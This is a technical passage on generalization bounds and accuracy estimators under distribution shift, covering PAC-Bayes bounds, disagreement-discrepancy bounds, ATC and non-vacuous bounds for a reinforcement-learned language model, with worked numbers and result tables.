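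$$\mathbb{E}_h R_T(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_h \hat R_w(h) + M\,\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)m}$$

where R̂_w is the weighted error on the source sample. The underlying theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, but a weighted loss can be as high as M. The proof therefore divides the loss by M, applies the theorem and multiplies the result by M again. This restores the first term but leaves the sampling penalty M times as large. With a divergence of 5,000, 100,000 examples, γ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.10 without shift and 1.10 with M = 11. The penalty alone makes the bound vacuous, even if the network makes no errors.

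Germain and colleagues published a second bound in 2016 that also multiplies the errors. If we draw two networks from the posterior for a task with two labels, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their average risk is half their disagreement rate plus the rate at which both are wrong. The learner can measure disagreement in the target without labels, and the rate of shared errors in the target is at most M times the rate in the source. If M is 11 and the networks disagree on 6% of the target and are both wrong on 4% of the source, the bound is 6%/2 + 11 × 4% = 47% before any sampling penalty. Importance weighting is usually tighter because it gives each error its own weight instead of applying the largest weight to all of them.

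An earlier bound by Germain and colleagues leaves the sampling penalty unchanged and adds two shift terms to the source risk: half the change in the disagreement rate and the change in the rate of shared errors. Computing the second term requires target labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied for the comparison. The fourth bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the source and target averages of any function in a family of smooth functions. This bound assumes that the network's expected error, as a function of the input, belongs to that family, and no test can confirm this without overlap.

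All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks.

### Priors learned from part of the data

The main cause was the KL divergence between prior and posterior. Both were normal distributions over the network's weights with the same standard deviation s. The prior was centred on the weights before training and the posterior on the weights after training. The divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2s². If a million weights each move by 0.003 and s is 0.03, the divergence is 9/0.0018 = 5,000. When a network is trained from random weights, they soon move much further than that.

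The remedy is to train the prior too, a method Dziugaite and colleagues developed for ordinary learning. Breitholtz and Johansson trained a network for one pass over a share of the source data, such as 30%, and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then continued training on all the source data to get the posterior. The bound remains valid as long as it is computed on examples that weren't used to train the prior. If each weight moves by 0.0003 after the prior is fixed, the divergence falls from 5,000 to 50. With 70,000 examples left for the bound, the penalty for M = 11 falls from 1.10 to 0.017.

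With such priors, some of the bounds dropped below 1. The additive bound was the tightest overall on both tasks, with importance weighting close behind. The additive bound used target labels, which a learner would not have, so importance weighting gave the tightest bound that a learner could compute. However, Breitholtz and Johansson knew the exact weights because they had mixed the data themselves. A hospital would have to estimate the weights, and the two researchers warn that even small errors may change the bound considerably. The bound with the maximum mean discrepancy remained loose because the distance between the source and target inputs was large and did not depend on the network, so training could not reduce it.

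The X-ray result also depends heavily on the design of the task. CheXpert images never occur in the target, so their weight is zero, and the weighted error depends only on the source's 22,424 labelled ChestX-ray14 images, which were drawn at random from the same collection as the target. Anyone with these images could keep 5,000 out of training and count the network's errors on them to estimate the target risk to within about 2 percentage points. Many benchmark tasks have no source images drawn from the target collection. In a common one, the source contains photographs of house numbers and the target contains handwritten digits, so the two do not overlap and the importance-weighted bound does not apply.

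The bounds were also a poor guide to when to stop training. They rose as the weights moved away from the prior, so they were not lowest when target accuracy was highest. They tended to be lower for architectures that performed better, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider this inconclusive.

### Discrepancy and measured target error

A loose bound could still help in choosing between networks if it rose and fell with the target risk. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested this for the discrepancy bounds in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021). They trained about 12,000 networks on three DomainBed datasets: rotated MNIST digits, photos from several collections (VLCS), and a mixture of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS). Training was ordinary throughout, with 100 random settings for each combination of dataset and training environments.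 They used half of the target data to estimate the terms of the bounds and the other half to measure the target error.

The table gives each quantity's rank correlation with the target error. A value of 1 means the quantity ranks the networks exactly as their target errors do, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Quantity | With λ | Without λ |
|---|---|---|
| Source error + H-divergence | 0.22 | 0.03 |
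| Source error + HΔH-divergence, one source | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Source error + HΔH-divergence, several sources | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Source error alone | – | 0.71 |

Only the right-hand column is available without target labels. In that column, adding a divergence to the source error gave a much worse ranking than the source error alone.

Vedantam and colleagues found that the divergence, not λ, made the bounds loose. The networks' features usually allowed one classifier to do well on both source and target, but they also made it easy to tell the two apart. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane, the label depends only on height, and all source points lie to the left of all target points. A vertical line separates source from target perfectly, so the divergence for linear classifiers is as large as possible, even though a horizontal line labels every point correctly. The divergence would be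 just as large if the target labels were reversed.

The divergence did carry some information. When Vedantam and colleagues fitted separate weights to the source error and the HΔH-divergence for each set of environments, the correlation rose to 0.77, compared with 0.34 for a single set of weights across all environments. Fitting the weights requires target errors, which a learner facing a new hospital would not have.

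Some quantities that don't come from a theorem correlated better with the target error. The entropy of a network's predictions on target inputs, which measures how uncertain those predictions are, had a correlation of 0.73 with the target error. Its correlation was higher than the source error's on rotated digits (0.85 versus 0.74) but lower on the other two datasets.

### The disagreement bound

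Instead of λ, the disagreement bound relies on a search for labels that would be harmful to one particular network h. Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a critic for this, a second classifier f that should agree with h in the source and disagree with it in the target. The critic's discrepancy is Δ(h, f) = R_T(h, f) − R_S(h, f), and the bound's only assumption is that the true labelling rule has a discrepancy no larger than this. With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that

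$$R_T(h) \;\le\; \hat R_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,f) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

for n_S labelled source examples and n_T unlabelled target inputs that played no part in training. The last term comes from one application of Hoeffding's inequality. Each source example changes the estimate by between −1/n_S and 1/n_S, and each target input by between 0 and 1/n_T. The penalty does not depend on the number of parameters, because the held-out data test only one network and one critic. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, it is 0.034. With only 68 target inputs, as in the smallest test sets that Rosenfeld and Garg used, it is 0.19.

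The bound depends on which critics the learner considers, since too broad a search gives a vacuous bound and too narrow a search may give a false one. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear functions of the features the network has already learned. They cite evidence that a new linear layer on these features is often enough for good accuracy under shift, which suggests that the true rule may be close to linear in those features.

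Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate this with circles and squares in the plane. A linear classifier separates the two shapes in the source, and the target consists of points elsewhere whose labels are unknown. A straight line can separate source from target, so bounds based on the H-divergence or the HΔH-divergence are vacuous no matter where the classifier's boundary lies. In one arrangement, only a curved boundary could fit the source and reverse the classifier on the whole target. The best linear critic disagrees with the classifier on about half the target, so their bound is about 0.5. In another arrangement, a straight line can fit the source and reverse every target label, so their bound is 1. They regard this vacuous bound as correct because the true labels could follow a simple rule that makes the classifier wrong on the whole target.

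The red-pixel example works the same way. Suppose the network computes x and its features are x and y. A linear critic that agrees with the network when y is 0 must give dogs a higher score than cats. Changing y to 1 shifts both scores by the same amount, so the critic cannot reverse both labels. At best it labels every animal in the target a dog. If half of them are cats, the bound is 0.5, whereas a class containing x ⊕ y would give 1. But if x ⊕ y were one of the features, the critic could use it and the bound would be 1.

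Whether the assumption holds also depends on how well the search for a critic works, since it concerns the critic that training finds and not the best one that exists. As with the HΔH-divergence, a poor search can make the bound too low. Earlier work encouraged disagreement with a loss that can fall without limit on a single input, so a critic can reach a very low loss while still agreeing with h on most of the target. Rosenfeld and Garg designed a convex loss without this flaw. Averaged over their datasets, the discrepancy on held-out data was 0.33 with the new loss and 0.17 with the old one.

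### Estimators without a theorem

Other methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled target inputs, without a guarantee. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted label. ATC sets a threshold so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error. The estimated target error is the share of target inputs with confidence below that threshold. For example, if a network misclassifies 5% of source images, and 5% of source images have confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 12% of target images fall below 0.7, ATC estimates a target error of 12%.

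Simpler methods estimate the target error from the network's average confidence on the target, or by adding the drop in average confidence between source and target to the source error. Another method, confidence optimal transport (COT), computes the optimal transport distance between the network's predicted probabilities on the target and the labels of the source examples.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek and colleagues, 2022) estimates target accuracy from how often several networks agree with each other. On many benchmarks, plotting different networks' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives nearly a straight line after rescaling (accuracy on the line). The paper found that where this holds, plotting target agreement against source agreement for pairs of networks gives nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels. If pairs that agree on 95% of source inputs agree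 on 88% of target inputs, a network with 95% source accuracy should have a target accuracy of about 88%.

Each method assumes that some pattern persists under shift and fails when it does not. Suppose several fully confident networks have all learned x ⊕ y in the red-pixel example. On the yellow-pixel photos, they always agree and remain fully confident, so confidence and agreement both suggest perfect accuracy, but every prediction is wrong. Less extreme failures occur in practice. Vedantam and colleagues found that networks with the same source accuracy often differed substantially in target accuracy, so a line fitted to source and target accuracy would have predicted many of the target accuracies poorly.

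### Coverage against average error

Rosenfeld and Garg compared their bound with four of these estimators on 11 image datasets. The shifts included new hospitals, later satellite photos, image corruptions and unfamiliar kinds of object. They report the mean absolute error of the predictions and their coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted. They set δ to 0.01. Some critics used all the features in the last layer, while others used only the logits, which are the network's scores for each label.

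| Method | Coverage | Mean error | Coverage, domain-adversarial | Mean error, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 0.11 | 3% | 0.11 |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 0.11 | 2% | 0.11 |
| ATC | 29% | 0.07 | 13% | 0.09 |
| COT | 26% | 0.07 | 17% | 0.08 |
| Disagreement bound, all features | 100% | 0.28 | 100% | 0.19 |
| Disagreement bound, logits | 99% | 0.15 | 75% | 0.09 |
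| Logits, without the sampling penalty | 76% | 0.09 | 43% | 0.06 |

For networks without domain-adversarial training, the bound from all features never fell below the true error but exceeded it by 28 percentage points on average. Restricting the critic to the logits roughly halved this excess, but the bound was then too low in about one case in 90. ATC was off by only 7 points on average, but it usually underestimated the error. Its estimate was at least as high as the true error in only 29% of cases, compared with about half for an estimator with no systematic bias. Such estimators underestimated the error by more as the true accuracy fell.

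Choosing between features and logits also trades breadth against tightness. When Rosenfeld and Garg further restricted the critics to a few main directions in the features, the bounds became even tighter, but eventually many were false.

One can also make an estimator more cautious by adding a constant. Rosenfeld and Garg chose the constant to target 95% coverage using all datasets but one, then tested it on the remaining dataset. ATC then covered 94% of cases with a mean error of 0.15, the same as the bound from logits. COT also covered 94%, with a mean error of 0.14. The mean errors therefore give little reason to prefer the bound, but in the cases not covered, adjusted ATC overestimated accuracy by 9 points on average and adjusted COT by 6.5, compared with 0.1 for the bound.

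High coverage does not prove the assumption, because the sampling penalty alone can make a bound hold. Target labels allow a direct test, which confirms the assumption if the measured target error is far enough below the source error plus the discrepancy. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this test to shifts with at least 500 target examples, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly confirming the assumption. They confirmed it for 56% of the shifts with all features and 26% with logits, and the rest remain undecided.

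### Why domain-adversarial training breaks the assumption

With logits, coverage fell from 99% to 75% for networks with domain-adversarial training, which adjusts features until a second network cannot distinguish source from target. Such training also limits the critic's discrepancy. Given a critic f, we can guess that an input comes from the target when f and h disagree, and from the source when they agree. If source and target inputs are equally common, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ(h, f))/2. If training ensures that no such guess is right more than 55% of the time, every critic's discrepancy is at most 0.10, but the discrepancy between h and the true labels can still be larger.

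The earlier example from Zhao and colleagues shows how far off the bound can be. After alignment, the source and target features had the same distribution, but their labels were reversed. Every critic then disagrees with h equally often on both domains, so h's discrepancy is 0. If h makes no source errors, the bound is only the sampling penalty, while h's target risk is 1.

In the experiments, when the error bound from logits was too low for these networks, it overestimated accuracy by 5 points on average, compared with 10 for ATC. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this problem from the form of the assumption. There is no similar way to predict when ATC will fail, because nobody has stated a simple condition under which it works.

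### A computed bound for language models

The networks in these tests classify images. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) computes bounds for a language model with four billion parameters. During training, the model writes answers to problems and receives a reward for those that a program marks correct. The main result assumes no distribution shift, but an extension covers other target distributions.

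The main bound is a version of the finite-class bound, in which the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors. If C bits are enough to describe everything that training changed, there are at most 2^C possible results of that length, so C ln 2 plays the role of ln N. For m training problems, the true accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least the measured accuracy minus

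$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}} + \Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(3/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here m₀ is the number of training problems used to measure accuracy and n is the number of answers per problem. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the proof treats these random choices as a separate input, drawn in advance. Each answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random input and the model.

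To make C small, Zhu and colleagues trained a teacher model in the usual way. They then trained a student to imitate it, changing only 3,984 numbers and rounding each to one of five values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and describing its changes took less than a kilobyte. The penalties below follow from the formula with δ = 0.05, 4,096 measured problems and 64 answers to each.

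| Task | Training problems | Description length, bits | Penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These values agree with the gaps of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the model before training, so the bounds show that training improved accuracy. When database answers score −1, 0 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, the range of scores doubles, which doubles the penalty to about 0.12. For this case, an appendix to the paper reports a gap of 0.08, which is harder to reproduce but close to what the formula gives without its first term.

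The bound also requires the original model to be independent of the training problems, just as a learned prior must be independent of the data used in the bound. These problems come largely from public collections. If the original model had been trained on some of them, the guarantee would not strictly apply to new problems.

### Scored samples from the target

The extension to other distributions does not measure or limit the shift at all. It assumes that someone can draw m′ random problems from the target and score the model's answers. If the choice of model did not depend on those problems, its target accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

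$$\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}$$

with n′ answers per problem. With 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, this is 2.4 points. The description length has disappeared, so the model can have any number of parameters, and no term depends on the distance between source and target. This is the calculation that gave a margin of about 10 points for 200 labelled X-rays, with an allowance for random answers. It also works when the target equals the source. With about half a million training problems available, setting aside 4,096 of them would have given a tighter guarantee than compression did, even for the uncompressed teacher.

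Zhu and colleagues tested each of the four specialised models on the other three tasks. They call all twelve bounds non-vacuous, and nine exceeded the original model's accuracy. The mathematics model transferred best, with a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's measured accuracy. The database model did worst on mathematics, where its guarantee was 4 points below the original model. No model trained on another task had a guaranteed accuracy above 13% on database queries. The sampling penalty was the same small amount there as on the other tasks, so these bounds are low because the models did badly on the queries.

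Each of the twelve bounds holds with 95% confidence on its own. For all twelve to hold at once with 95% confidence, the penalty would have to rise from 2.4 to 3.1 points.

Scoring takes little work here because a program does it, but the program needs something to check against, such as a reference answer for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a piece of code. X-rays have no such check, so a radiologist has to label them. The sample must also come from the distribution on which people will use the model. A score on 4,096 textbook problems bounds the accuracy on more problems from the same textbooks, but not on the questions that users will ask next year.
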